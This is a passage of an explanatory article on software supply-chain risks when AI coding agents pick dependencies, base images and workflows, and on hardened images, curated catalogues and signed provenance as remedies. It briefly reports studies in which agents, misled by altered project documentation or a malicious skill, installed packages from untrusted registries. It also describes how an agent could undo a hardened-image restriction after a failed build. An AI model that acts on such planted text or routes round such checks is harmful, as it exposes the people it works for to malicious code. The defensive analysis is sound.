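# Hardened base images and software supply-chain trust for AI coding agents

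## What an agent fetches when it builds software

An AI coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests the results in a loop until a programming task is complete. The harness, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or OpenCode, is the program that runs this loop and carries out the model's requests. Much of the finished software is other people's work. A hundred-line web service depends on an operating system, a language runtime and packages written by strangers, and the agent downloads most of this code during the session. The software supply chain is the whole path from those strangers' source code to the running service, and supply-chain security is the effort to keep vulnerable or malicious code out of it.

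Agents now make many of the choices along that path. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 changes to dependencies (third-party code that a project uses) across 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Agents wrote 33,596 of the pull requests (proposed code changes) in the sample, and people wrote 6,618. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that agents select dependencies and change the related build configuration with little human oversight.

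The session below is invented, but every step is ordinary. A developer asks an agent for a small web service that reads from a database. The agent writes a build recipe, declares two packages, adds an automated workflow and runs the build.

### The base image

A Dockerfile is a list of instructions for building a container image. An image is a packaged file system from which a program can start in isolation from the rest of the machine.

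```dockerfile
FROM python:3.12
COPY requirements.txt .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
COPY . .
CMD ["python", "app.py"]
```

The first line names the base image, on which the service's own image is built. Docker downloads it from Docker Hub, a registry (a service that distributes images or packages). The image consists of layers, each a fixed set of file changes. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* lists the layers of a typical Python application from bottom to top: basic commands, the Python runtime and its package installer pip, the application's list of packages, the packages themselves, and the source code. Any flaw in the lower layers ends up in the finished service unless a later step fixes it.

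The Python image belongs to the Docker Official Images, a collection that Docker describes as maintained and vetted. Its maintainers can change the image, and so can anyone who obtains their publishing rights. The `3.12` in the recipe gives little protection because it is a tag, a label that the publisher can move to a different image, as Docker's *5 Software Supply Chain Security Best Practices for Development Teams* (2026) warns. These changes are usually welcome because they deliver security patches. A recipe can instead specify a digest, which is a cryptographic hash of the image. An altered image has a different digest, so the build will not use it. Docker's *Building best practices* recommends digests for integrity but notes that a project using them opts out of automatic security fixes.

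Docker downloads and unpacks the image without running any of its code. That code first runs at the `RUN` line, when Docker starts the image's shell, which then starts the image's copy of pip. So whoever publishes the base image also supplies the program that installs everything else.

### The packages

The agent's two packages, a web framework and a database driver, are listed in `requirements.txt`, the manifest that declares the project's dependencies. Pip looks up the names in PyPI, the public Python registry, and normally takes the newest release that fits if the manifest gives no version. Agents handle this part well. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 small tasks that never mentioned a dependency, ten of them in Python. In the 44 Python runs where an agent used the expected package, it never declared a version that excluded the latest release, mostly because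 it used a package-manager command to look up the version.

Declaring two packages can install dozens, because each package brings its own dependencies, and those bring theirs. These indirect dependencies are called transitive dependencies. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average package from npm, the JavaScript registry, means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Any of those maintainers, or anyone who steals a maintainer's credentials, can publish a new release.

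A lockfile reduces the risk of fetching a malicious package by recording the exact version of every package the installer chose, and often a hash of each file. According to *Secure installs*, from PyPA, the group that maintains pip, pip does not check for remote tampering by default. A stricter mode requires a locally stored hash for every package, including transitive dependencies, and stops the install if one is missing. The hash that PyPI sends does not count, because an attacker who could replace the file could also replace the hash. But if an agent creates the lockfile an hour after a malicious release, it records the hash of the malicious file, and later installs will accept that file.

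A package's format determines when its code first runs. A wheel is a prebuilt archive, and *Use “pip install” safely* explains that installing one only involves unpacking it and moving the files into place. A source distribution must be built first, so pip creates a temporary environment, downloads the build requirements, and calls the package's build code, as PyPA's *Build System Interface* sets out. The temporary environment keeps versions apart but is not a security barrier. According to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*, build code runs with the user's own permissions and can read, for example, the keys a developer uses to log in to servers. Even if both declared packages are installed from wheels, build code will still run if a single transitive dependency exists only as source, as Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* notes.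 Pip has an option to refuse all source distributions.

A wheel only delays running a package's code until the application imports it. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes a compromise of the `lightning` package that started this way. An agent usually tests its own code right after installing packages, so the delay may be a minute or less.

If the service had been written in JavaScript, the package manager would until recently have run code during installation by default. npm packages can include install scripts, which GitHub, which runs npm, called the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). In July 2026, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced version 12 of the npm tool, which no longer runs dependencies' scripts unless the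 project allows them. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the block also covers native code builds that start without an explicit script. It doesn't stop code that runs when a package is imported.

### The workflow

Last, the agent adds a workflow file for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests a project on GitHub's machines whenever somebody pushes new code. The workflow consists largely of actions, which are reusable steps written by other people. A typical line reads `uses: actions/checkout@v4`, where `v4` is again a tag that its owner can move.

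The agents did worse with GitHub Actions than with Python. In all 60 GitHub Actions runs that Sharma and colleagues recorded without their own safeguard, 30 for each agent, the agent wrote a floating tag from memory, such as version 4 of an action whose latest release was 7.0.1. GitHub Actions has no package-manager command for looking up the current version. People often use floating tags too. *Pin GitHub Actions* found in June 2025 that among the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, only 3 per cent of those using actions fixed all of them to an exact commit. The commit hash serves the same purpose as an image digest, and GitHub calls it the only way to use an action as an immutable release. However, the monitoring company Datadog warns that an action fixed in this way may itself fetch a container image by a floating tag.

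The action's code first runs after the push, away from the developer's laptop, but GitHub says a compromised action would still have access to all secrets configured on the repository and might be able to write to it. In March 2025 attackers pushed malicious code to an existing tag of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a widely used action. According to Lullabot's *Always pin GitHub Actions to a commit hash* (2026), repositories that referred to the action by that tag automatically ran the new code and exposed their credentials.

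### Four ways it goes wrong

**A real package with a known vulnerability.** The agent picks a package or image in a version with a flaw already listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, where each entry is called a CVE. This failure needs no attacker at build time, but somebody may exploit the flaw once the service is running. A lookup when the agent chooses the version would reveal the flaw. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* applied that standard, labelling selections as vulnerable based on advisories available at the time of the pull request.

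Language models sometimes refer to packages that nobody has published, an error researchers call **package hallucination**. Usually the installation fails and some time is wasted. The error becomes dangerous when an attacker registers the invented name, a practice called **slopsquatting**, because the same command then succeeds and fetches the attacker's code.

A **look-alike package** has nearly the same name as a popular one, with two letters swapped or a hyphen missing, and the attacker relies on someone mistaking it for the original. People fell for this long before agents did. Tschacher, cited by Bagmar and Saraf, measured 45,334 installations of look-alikes in two weeks across the Python, JavaScript and Ruby registries. A related attack uses the exact name of a package but publishes it on a different registry. An attacker did this with an internal dependency of PyTorch, a machine-learning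 library, by publishing a package of the same name on the public index. The standard installation command fetched the attacker's package, which sent off login keys.

Attackers can publish **a malicious release of a genuine package**, so that both the package name and the registry are correct. They often start by tricking a maintainer into giving up an account or exploiting a weak workflow, according to GitHub's account of the past year's attacks. They then collect credentials from wherever their code runs and use them to publish infected versions of other packages. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) lists the March 2026 attack on Axios, a JavaScript package for web requests, among recent cases. Checking the spelling of the package name doesn't catch such a release, and a vulnerability lookup finds nothing until somebody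 has noticed the attack and published an advisory. The same failure occurred in a workflow in the `tj-actions` case.

### What changes when an agent does the choosing

A developer who types the same commands by hand faces all of these risks. Agents differ from developers in a few ways that may justify treating them separately, but researchers have measured only some of these differences.

The best-measured risk is that agents act on text that outsiders can write. Bagmar and Saraf asked agents to set up projects whose documentation or configuration had been altered. They tested nine combinations of model and harness and gave no security advice. The agents reliably caught crude misspellings of package names but installed from untrusted registries almost everywhere. With the same model, changing the harness reduced detection of one such attack from 10 of 10 runs to 9 of 30, so detection depends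 on more than the model. The agents raised no false alarms on projects without an attack, though Bagmar and Saraf call that test narrow. The study did not test human developers, so it does not show how a hurried developer would have done on the same projects.

Agents also take in outside text when they download components of their own, such as skills and MCP servers. A skill is a bundle of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a kind of task. An MCP server is a program that offers the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Sharma and colleagues cite work in which a malicious skill steered an agent towards an attacker's package during a harmless task.

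Whether an agent asks for approval before installing a package depends on its settings. Of the four harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested, Claude Code asked the user to approve commands, while Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor's command-line agent, which were started with flags for automatic execution, did not. None checked a package's name, source or version by itself. Bagmar and Saraf assume that developers who look at a command before running it sometimes notice an odd name or address, but they also cite studies in which developers judged dependencies by reputation and did not review the code. Vyskočil and colleagues expect that most people will sooner or later click "allow all", a plausible prediction that they base on experience rather than data.

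Because programs normally run with their user's permissions, an agent that runs directly on a laptop can read what its user can read, including stored logins, and so can any package it installs there. The build in the example exposes less because its container can read only the files and secrets that the developer or the agent passes into it. No one has measured how often agents' access has turned a small compromise into a large one. However, Vyskočil and colleagues report that the attackers who targeted LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, in March 2026 tried to steal the keys that agents use to log in to their model provider.

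Speed is the weakest of the claims. Bagmar and Saraf write that agents install packages faster than people do, but they timed neither. Which release an agent picks may matter more than how quickly it installs it. Attackers rely on a malicious release being widely installed before anyone notices, so since July 2026 Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. The agents' good record with Python therefore looks less reassuring, because the newest release is also the one that others have had the least time to inspect.

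### Three views of the remedy

One group would let agents build only from vetted packages and hardened images, which are base images cut down to what the application needs and kept patched. A second would accept only software with a signed record of its source and build process. A third would test each installation before it runs and keep credentials away from whatever does run. The groups disagree on whether a leaner image prevents break-ins or merely shortens the list of known vulnerabilities, and whether a valid proof of origin can expose a hijacked release. They also disagree on whether an agent should take the newest version or wait, and how far to rely on the model to reject an invented package name or a planted instruction.

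## The case for hardened images and curated catalogues

Vendors of hardened images and vetted packages argue that a company that doubts its coding agents' judgement should limit what the agents can download rather than try to improve that judgement. Chainguard, which rebuilds open-source software and sells access to the results, calls every download from a public registry a trust decision, and says that decision is close to a coin flip when nobody can prove who made the package and how. Stead, writing for Chainguard in *Securing the AI coding ecosystem*, says that agents make these decisions at machine speed, with no human in the loop.

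Chainguard would decide where packages come from before the agent's session starts. The agent can still decide that a service needs a web framework, but the framework comes from a collection that Chainguard has already compiled and signed. If the agent misspells a package name or invents one, the installation should fail because the collection has nothing under that name. This doesn't depend on the model spotting an untrusted registry, which Bagmar and Saraf's agents rarely did.

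Docker similarly argues in *Hardened Images Explained* (2026) that most known vulnerabilities in a container come from packages that arrived with the base image and that the application never calls. Docker says a general-purpose base image contains 400 or more packages, while a typical application needs 20 to 30. It gives no source for these figures, and *Why Hardened Images are Suddenly Everywhere* (Holterhoff, 2026) counts only about 100 packages in a full Ubuntu base. By either count, the base image includes many packages the application doesn't need, and a new vulnerability may turn up in any of them.

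Base images contain so much software because early Docker tutorials taught developers to start from a familiar Linux system with a shell and package manager. RedMonk analyst Holterhoff adds that removing software from the popular images later would have broken too many existing builds. RedMonk's clients include Docker, Chainguard and Red Hat. Google's distroless project began publishing images without a shell or package manager around 2017. Docker launched its hardened images in May 2025, and Red Hat followed a year later.

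### How a hardened image is made

Docker defines a hardened image as one that is minimal, kept patched, and supplied with records that outsiders can verify. A slim variant of an ordinary image doesn't qualify. Neither does an image that was stripped once of the packages a scanner flagged, because the next vulnerability will leave it exposed again.

Builders of hardened images start with a list of contents and choose each component for a purpose, instead of taking a whole distribution and deleting parts of it. Chainguard's smallest Python image, for example, holds only Python and its standard library. Docker publishes a definition file for each hardened image that sets out its packages, build steps, security settings and runtime configuration.

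Hardened images leave out the shell, the package manager, compilers and debugging tools. Docker's *Base image hardening* explains that without a shell an intruder can't type commands inside the container, and without a package manager neither the intruder nor a careless operator can add software after the build. Hardened images also run as an unprivileged user by default, whereas ordinary images usually run as root, the administrator account. Even if removing these tools shortens a scanner's report, that doesn't show that attackers need them.

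A conventional image takes its system packages as finished binaries from a distribution such as Debian. Docker instead compiles packages from the original projects' source code, so it can apply a patch without waiting for the distribution's next release. According to Docker's *Make zero CVEs your new default* (2026), it has done this for some Debian images, including Python, and is extending it to the rest. Chainguard compiles packages for Wolfi, a Linux distribution it designed for containers.

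Docker's system then monitors the original projects and the package repositories for new releases and security advisories. When a library gets a patch, the system rebuilds every supported image that contains it. Before the rebuild, an AI system checks the incoming code changes for faults such as inverted error checks and for suspicious behaviour by contributors. If it finds a likely problem, it blocks the automatic merge, and Docker's engineers examine the flagged code when the system's confidence is high. Most updates presumably pass without a person reading them. Docker then tests the finished image and scans it for malware, leaked secrets and vulnerabilities.

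Docker attaches the records before it publishes an image. The **SBOM** (software bill of materials) is a machine-readable list of the packages and versions in the image. When a new CVE appears, users can search the list instead of unpacking the image. Scanners also compare the list with known CVEs and report every match, including flaws that no attacker could reach. For example, if a compression library has a flaw in a feature that the image's builders switched off, a scanner still flags it because the library is on the list. The publisher can declare in a **VEX** document (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) that the flaw isn't exploitable in this image, and a scanner that reads VEX can then ignore the match.

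A VEX declaration is the publisher's own judgement, and the publisher advertises its images by their low vulnerability counts. Docker says it discloses every known CVE alongside its assessment, and accuses unnamed competitors of filtering theirs. A sceptical buyer can scan an image with and without the VEX data and compare the results.

Docker also attaches provenance (a signed statement of how and from what source it built the image) and a signature that reveals later tampering. A company can use these records to enforce its rules automatically, for instance by having its build pipeline block the deployment of anything whose base image lacks a signed SBOM.

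### What changes in the Dockerfile

A Python service can't install its packages in an image that has no pip, so vendors publish their images in at least two variants. The development variant includes a shell, a package manager and build tools, and the runtime variant leaves them out. In a **multi-stage build**, the first stage installs the packages in the development variant, and the second copies the installed files into the runtime variant. The finished image contains only the second stage. The University of Cambridge's *Build a multi-stage Dockerfile with our Python base images* also describes this pattern for the university's own images.

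Suppose the agent from the opening session simply puts Docker's hardened runtime image in the first line of its recipe. It must first log in, because Docker requires a free account to download these images. If it requests the `latest` tag, the download fails because the hardened images have no such tag, according to Docker's *Migrate from Alpine or Debian*. The agent must name a version instead, though that tag can still be moved to a different image. The build then stops at `RUN pip install`, because the image has neither a shell nor pip.

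A working version, adapted from the example in Docker's *Python*, looks like this:

```dockerfile
# Build stage: has a shell and pip
FROM dhi.io/python:3.13-alpine3.23-dev AS builder
WORKDIR /app
RUN python -m venv /app/venv
ENV PATH="/app/venv/bin:$PATH"
COPY requirements.txt .
RUN pip install --no-cache-dir -r requirements.txt

# Runtime stage: has neither
FROM dhi.io/python:3.13-alpine3.23
WORKDIR /app
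ENV PATH="/app/venv/bin:$PATH"
COPY --from=builder /app/venv /app/venv
COPY app.py .
ENTRYPOINT ["python", "/app/app.py"]
```

The first stage creates a virtual environment (a folder that holds the service's packages), and the second stage copies it. The last line is now `ENTRYPOINT` instead of `CMD` because hardened images may define a different start command from ordinary ones. If an image already starts Python, the old `CMD` line would make Python look for a file called "python".

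Several other things that agents do routinely will also fail:

| What the agent tries | Where | Result | What it can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| `RUN apk add` to install a system tool | Runtime stage | The build stops: no shell, no package manager | Install it in the build stage and copy the files the service needs |
| Start the service through a shell script | Running container | The script doesn't start | Start Python directly, or choose a variant that includes a shell |
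| Open a shell to look for a bug | Running container | No shell to open | Attach Docker Debug, which supplies tools temporarily |
| Write to a folder that root owns | Running container | Permission error | Give the unprivileged user ownership of the folder |
| Listen on port 80 | Running container, under Kubernetes or Docker Engine before 20.10 | The system refuses | Listen on port 1025 or higher |

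An agent that copies this example uncritically could add a supply-chain risk while moving to a hardened image. The original recipe used a Debian-based image, and this one uses Alpine, which has a different C library. Docker advises staying with the same distribution when migrating. A database driver that pip installed as a wheel on Debian may have no wheel for Alpine. Pip would then have to build it from source, which adds a step that runs third-party code.

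More important, the `pip install` line works as it did before. It runs in a stage with a shell and a network connection, and it fetches from PyPI unless somebody has configured another source. The second stage then copies whatever packages pip installed into the finished service. A hardened base restricts what people and programs can do inside the running container, but it doesn't affect which Python packages the agent chooses.

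The agent can also undo the change. When a build fails, the easiest repairs are to use the development variant as the final image, which Docker permits but discourages, or to go back to `python:3.12`. So the restriction holds only if something outside the agent's control rejects the result. Docker offers its Scout policies for this purpose, and they check images on developers' machines and in the build pipeline. An agent can bypass a check that exists only at the registry, just as Docker says developers can.

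### Catalogues for language packages

Chainguard Libraries extends the idea to Python, JavaScript and Java packages. Chainguard finds a package's public source code, compiles it on its own systems and publishes the result with an SBOM and provenance. If it can't find the source, it doesn't build the package. It also avoids packages that use install scripts.

Building packages from source protects against attackers who alter the published package but not its source code. Chainguard cites Ultralytics, an image-recognition library. Attackers took over its build workflow and released four malicious versions on PyPI without modifying its source. With Lottie Player, an animation component, attackers used a stolen npm token to upload a version that emptied cryptocurrency wallets. A copy compiled from either project's clean source would not have contained the malware.

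Chainguard says that more than 98 per cent of malware has no publicly verifiable source code, citing "research" that its announcement doesn't identify. Even if the figure is right, it counts malicious packages rather than victims, and one hijacked popular library can reach more people than thousands of obscure fakes. Compiling from source also gives no protection if an attacker puts malicious code in the source itself.

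In 2024 an attacker planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux distributions. Chainguard lists the attack as preventable by rebuilding from source because, by its account, the source repository stayed clean and only the release files were malicious. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes an attacker who had gained the right to change the project's code and who hid the payload in test files and altered build scripts. That account makes it less certain that a rebuild would always have been safe.

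To use the catalogue, a developer or agent configures the package manager to fetch packages from Chainguard's server instead of the public registry. The install commands stay the same. Larger companies often put their own private registry in between, which fetches packages from the catalogue and keeps copies. A rebuilt package has different bytes, so its hash doesn't match the one in an existing lockfile and a strict install fails. Chainguard provides a command that replaces the old hashes. An agent should run it only once, during the migration, and should not learn to dismiss hash mismatches, because a tampered package produces the same error.

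In this basic form, the catalogue is an allowlist, and nobody can install a package it doesn't contain. PyPI alone has more than 600,000 packages, so gaps are inevitable. A build that needs a missing package fails until the catalogue includes it. Customers can request the package, and an automated system adds it if the source is available.

Chainguard offers an optional fallback that fills the gaps by fetching missing packages from the public registry. Its server scans them for malware and, by default, holds back releases less than seven days old. Administrators can add their own rules, such as blocking a package or allowing one with a written justification, and can preview a rule's effect before enforcing it. Cloudsmith, which sells private registries, recommends using a second source alongside Chainguard's JavaScript catalogue "for full coverage". The fallback and the second source both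 make more packages available, but they also bring the agent closer to the public registry that the catalogue was meant to replace. With the fallback on, a package that an attacker registered two weeks ago under a name the agent invented is past the seven-day hold, so only the malware scan can stop it.

Chainguard's scans and waiting period cover fallback packages only when its server fetches them. If the project's own configuration lists PyPI as an additional source, pip goes there directly and skips both checks. Pip gives neither source priority, so a newer release on PyPI can be installed instead of the vetted one. Chainguard's *Error messages* warns that this setup may install a package that Chainguard has blocked. Yet Chainguard's guide for Cursor users recommends the same setup when a Python package is missing. An agent that reads the guide while trying to repair a failed build will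 find instructions for bypassing the catalogue.

### Chainguard inside Cursor

In April 2026 Chainguard and Cursor, the maker of a widely used AI code editor, announced a partnership to make Chainguard's catalogue "the trust layer for open source" in Cursor. The catalogue then offered more than 2,300 container images and, by Chainguard's count, millions of library versions. The announcement cited malware that had recently spread through Trivy, LiteLLM, Telnyx and Axios. Chainguard has since added a similar plugin for Kiro, Amazon's coding tool.

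The integration is a plugin from Cursor's marketplace. *Build Safely With AI*, a set of Chainguard training slides, lists nine skills and four MCP servers in the plugin. The agent can use them to find an image in the catalogue, inspect its SBOM, look up security advisories, compare versions and rewrite a Dockerfile. The user needs a Chainguard account and credentials in the environment where Cursor runs its commands. They then ask the agent in plain English to move the project to Chainguard's images and libraries, and it edits the Dockerfile and the package configuration.

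Stead writes that after installing the plugin "your agent is building on trusted sources from that point forward". The user guide is more cautious. It says that Cursor's output depends on the prompt and the project, and it tells users to review all changes before building or deploying. The plugin makes the catalogue easy to use, but neither page describes it as blocking access to Docker Hub or PyPI.

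In the training slides, the presenter asks the agent to migrate a small Python application to Chainguard Libraries, then has to send a second prompt to remove a fallback, which suggests that the agent's first attempt could still install packages from PyPI. The presenter also forbids the agent to install anything outside a container and asks it to write that rule into an instruction file for later sessions. A model may follow such a file reliably, but the file doesn't enforce the rule. A company that wants to guarantee that its agents don't use public registries would have to block those registries on its network.

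### Docker's present terms

Docker made its hardened images free in December 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also allows users to modify and redistribute them. By August 2026 the catalogue held more than 4,000 images, along with a growing set of hardened MCP servers. The free tier includes the SBOMs, VEX data, provenance and signatures. What Docker charges for is mainly a deadline and the right to have images altered:

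| | Community | Select | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | From $5,000 per repository | On request |
| Deadline for security fixes | None | 7 days | 7 days |
| Customised images that Docker rebuilds | None | Up to 5 | Unlimited |
| Variants for US government security standards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patches after the original project ends support | No | No | Up to 5 more years, at extra cost |

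Docker's product page promises fixes within seven days for critical vulnerabilities, while its documentation promises them for both critical and high-severity ones. A December 2025 version of Docker's *Enterprise support* set the deadline at seven working days after the original project made a fix available, and allowed exceptions. Under those terms, a flaw that the original developers take a month to fix could stay in the image for more than a month without Docker missing its deadline.

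InfoQ (2025) reported that Chainguard gave away images of the latest version of each program and sold production images with patching deadlines. By May 2026 it also offered new customers five free images of their choice, and it opened its libraries to everyone until the end of June.

### Modules that people have certified

The commercial catalogues mostly establish where a component came from and whether it has known flaws. Enyedi proposes a stricter collection, the human-certified module repository, in which reviewers examine every component before an agent may use it.

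A module would pass through four stages. First, automated checks confirm that its provenance is complete, its dependencies are in order and anyone can reproduce the build from source. Auditors then read the sensitive parts of the code and look for patterns known from past attacks, such as altered build scripts. Next, testers run the module in an isolated environment and compare its behaviour with its description. Finally, reviewers assign an assurance level and publish the module with a machine-readable record of its origin, permissions and dependencies. More than one person has to approve each module, so that winning over a single maintainer, as the attacker did in the XZ case, isn't enough to get malicious code published.

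The record also includes an interface contract specifying the inputs the module accepts, what it returns and which conditions always hold. A contract for a payment module might require that the amount be positive and that a repeated request never charge a customer twice. The agent would search only the certified collection and receive the chosen modules' contracts in its prompt, and the build system would check the finished program's provenance. The proposal therefore also covers cases where the agent picks a sound component but connects it wrongly, which hardened images do not address.

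Enyedi has not built or tested such a repository. He argues that it would have mitigated the SolarWinds, Log4Shell and XZ incidents, but this is reasoning after the fact, and an auditor could also have missed a well-hidden backdoor. His nearest precedent is Azure Verified Modules, a collection of templates for setting up Microsoft's cloud services. It shows that a company's own engineers can keep dozens of modules to a common standard. He lists certifying thousands of modules as an open problem and presents the repository as an extra layer for critical systems, not as a replacement for npm or PyPI. That limited scope seems right, since every new release of every module would need another review.

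### Compatibility, delay and cost

Adopting a hardened image can take more than the one-line Dockerfile change Docker advertises. Docker's migration guide lists seven differences, and the small service above needed a second stage and a new start command. Minimus, a competing vendor, had an AI assistant migrate a sample application, and the assistant concluded that the file needed "a genuine multi-stage restructure, not a base-image swap". To address these difficulties, Docker offers image variants that restore common shell tools, and temporary debugging tools for containers that lack them.

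The vendors also disagree about compatibility. Docker's *Why We Chose the Harder Path* criticises competitors who make customers adopt a Linux distribution that their teams have never run or tested, whereas Docker hardens Debian and Alpine. Chainguard, which has its own distribution, calls its artifacts drop-in compatible and offers an AI tool that replaces the base images and tests the builds. Coding agents may well weaken the compatibility objection, because they can take over the tedious work of rewriting a Dockerfile and running the tests until they pass, though so far the evidence comes from vendors' demonstrations.

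Delay is a harder objection to answer, because each release has to pass through the catalogue before it reaches the user. For images, Docker says it can patch within days of an upstream fix, and sometimes before the original project does, but it sets no deadline for the free tier. For libraries that come through Chainguard's fallback, the seven-day wait also applies to urgent security fixes. An administrator can override the wait for a particular release, but must also exempt any other new packages it needs. An agent working at night has to wait until someone does this. Chainguard also copies serious fixes into older versions of some Python and Java packages, so a project can fix a vulnerability without moving to the newest release.

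Docker can answer concerns about cost by pointing to its free tier. It also says that companies that harden their own images spend engineers' time on patching, rebuilding and testing. But the paid tiers charge for each repository that holds a hardened image, so ten images with a patching deadline would start at $50,000 at the listed price, before any negotiated discount. A small team is more likely to use the free images and accept that fixes have no guaranteed deadline.

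Taking all images and packages from one vendor also makes that vendor an attractive target for attackers. SolarWinds was a trusted supplier, and about 18,000 organisations downloaded its compromised update, which carried a genuine signature. Docker replies that auditors can check the signed SBOM and provenance of every image themselves instead of taking its word.

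## The case for signatures and build provenance

If customers can check Docker's signed records themselves, they can check any other publisher's the same way, so they may not need the catalogue. This is roughly the view behind a set of open standards for proving where software came from. An agent could install a package from any publisher, provided a program first confirms which source code went into it and which system built it.

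The fullest statement of this view is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for secure software builds. Two of its principles are "trust platforms, verify artifacts" and "trust code, not individuals", where an artifact is any finished file, such as a package or an image. Thousands of people can upload packages to a public registry, and any of them can lose a password or turn malicious. Far fewer services build those packages. Security engineers can examine a few build services by hand, and software can then check every package those services sign.

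Signature checks suit an agent that installs packages without human oversight, because the agent doesn't have to judge whether a source looks trustworthy. The result of a check doesn't depend on what text the agent has just read, and a package manager can run the check before any of the package's code runs.

The common format for the signed records comes from in-toto, a framework for proving that authorised parties carried out each step of building and releasing software. An in-toto attestation has three layers. The predicate holds the claim, such as how a build ran. The statement ties that claim to particular files by their digests, and the envelope adds the signature. An attestation therefore states what the signer is claiming, whereas a bare signature on a file shows only that somebody with the key signed it, so signer and reader must agree separately on what the signature means.

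Registries offer trusted publishing, which lets a maintainer register a build workflow that uploads releases under its own short-lived identity, so there is no stored password or token to steal. This controls who may upload a release but doesn't record how the files were built, which is the role of provenance, and a release can have either without the other. Maintainers may still be able to upload by hand after registering a workflow, though crates.io, the Rust registry, has a setting that rejects uploads made with tokens.

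### Signing without a long-lived key

A conventional signing key may last for years, and anyone who copies it can sign whatever they like. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces it with a key that makes one signature. For a release built on GitHub Actions, the process runs as follows:

1. The release workflow asks GitHub for an OpenID Connect token. OpenID Connect is the protocol that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. Here the token carries GitHub's signature and names the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag.
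2. A signing tool such as Cosign creates a key pair. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the workflow's identity. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the artifact or its attestation and discards the private key, which Sigstore's servers never receive.
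5. The digest, the signature and the certificate go into Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but allows no changes to old ones.
6. Whoever installs the package checks the certificate against Fulcio's root certificate, the signature against the public key in the certificate, and the log entry against Rekor's key.

The certificate has usually expired by the last step, but the log entry's timestamp shows that the signing took place while the certificate was still valid. The installing tool needs genuine copies of Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key, which Sigstore distributes through The Update Framework, a system for delivering files securely.

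The certificate identifies a workflow, whereas an older certificate might have identified a person. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of five package registries, gives an example from undici, a JavaScript library for web requests. With the web address omitted, the identity is `nodejs/undici/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main`, which specifies the repository, the workflow file and the branch.

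Fulcio relies entirely on the token, so anyone who can change what a project's release workflow runs can obtain a genuine certificate in the project's name. The log reveals such misuse only to people who check it, and Sigstore's *Security model* states that long-term trust depends on monitoring. Rekor's operator could also forge timestamps, more easily over a short period than a long one. To make this harder, Rekor signs its timestamps, and Sigstore keeps them as evidence.

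### What a provenance statement contains

The signature covers a statement in the in-toto format. For undici it might look like the simplified version below, in which short labels replace web addresses and the hashes are invented:

```json
{
  "subject": [{"name": "undici", "digest": {"sha512": "9f2c..."}}],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "GitHub Actions workflow",
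      "externalParameters": {
        "workflow": {
          "repository": "nodejs/undici",
          "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml",
          "ref": "refs/heads/main"
        }
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"uri": "nodejs/undici", "digest": {"gitCommit": "41d8..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {"builder": {"id": "GitHub-hosted runner"}}
  }
}
```

| Field | What it records | Does the consumer check it? |
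|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The files that the build produced, with their digests | Yes, against the downloaded file |
| `builder.id` | The build service, including the people and hardware behind it | Yes, against a list of accepted services |
| `buildType` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the parameters | Yes |
| `externalParameters` | Everything that the person starting the build could set | Yes, all of it |
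| `internalParameters` | Settings that the build service chose | No need, since the consumer already trusts the service |
| `resolvedDependencies` | What the build downloaded, including the exact source commit | Optional |

The external parameters need the closest attention because an attacker can set them. A trustworthy service will build whatever repository somebody points it at and record that repository accurately. SLSA therefore recommends that verifiers reject any parameter they don't recognise. The list of downloads is less dependable because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at the highest build level. The list may therefore omit a tool that the build fetched.

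### The levels, old and new

SLSA's current version, 1.2, has separate tracks for builds and for source code. SLSA's *Build* grades builds by how hard it would be to forge their provenance:

| Level | Requirement | What forging the provenance takes |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | There may be nothing to forge |
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned | Almost no effort |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
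| Build L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing secrets away from the project's own build steps | Exploiting a flaw beyond most attackers' abilities |

L3 still depends on an honest build service. A malicious insider at the service could defeat it, so consumers decide which services to accept and up to what level. A package can't raise its own level by claiming a higher one, because the verifier looks up the signer and builder in its own list and reads the level from there.

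Some recent papers describe an early draft of SLSA, which had a single scale from 1 to 4. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026), for example, presents a Level 4 that requires two-party review and hermetic builds, meaning builds sealed off from undeclared inputs. Version 1.0 dropped the requirements for source code and kept three build levels, and version 1.2 brought source code back on its own track. The current build track has no Level 4, so a supplier who advertises "SLSA 4" is either using the old draft or mistaken.

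### Checking one package

Suppose an agent wants to install undici, and its company has written down what a genuine release looks like. In an invented notation, the rule could read:

```yaml
package: undici
source_repository: nodejs/undici
signing_workflow: nodejs/undici/.github/workflows/release.yml
allowed_refs: [main, any release tag]
builder: GitHub-hosted runner
minimum_level: Build L2
if_provenance_is_missing: block
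```

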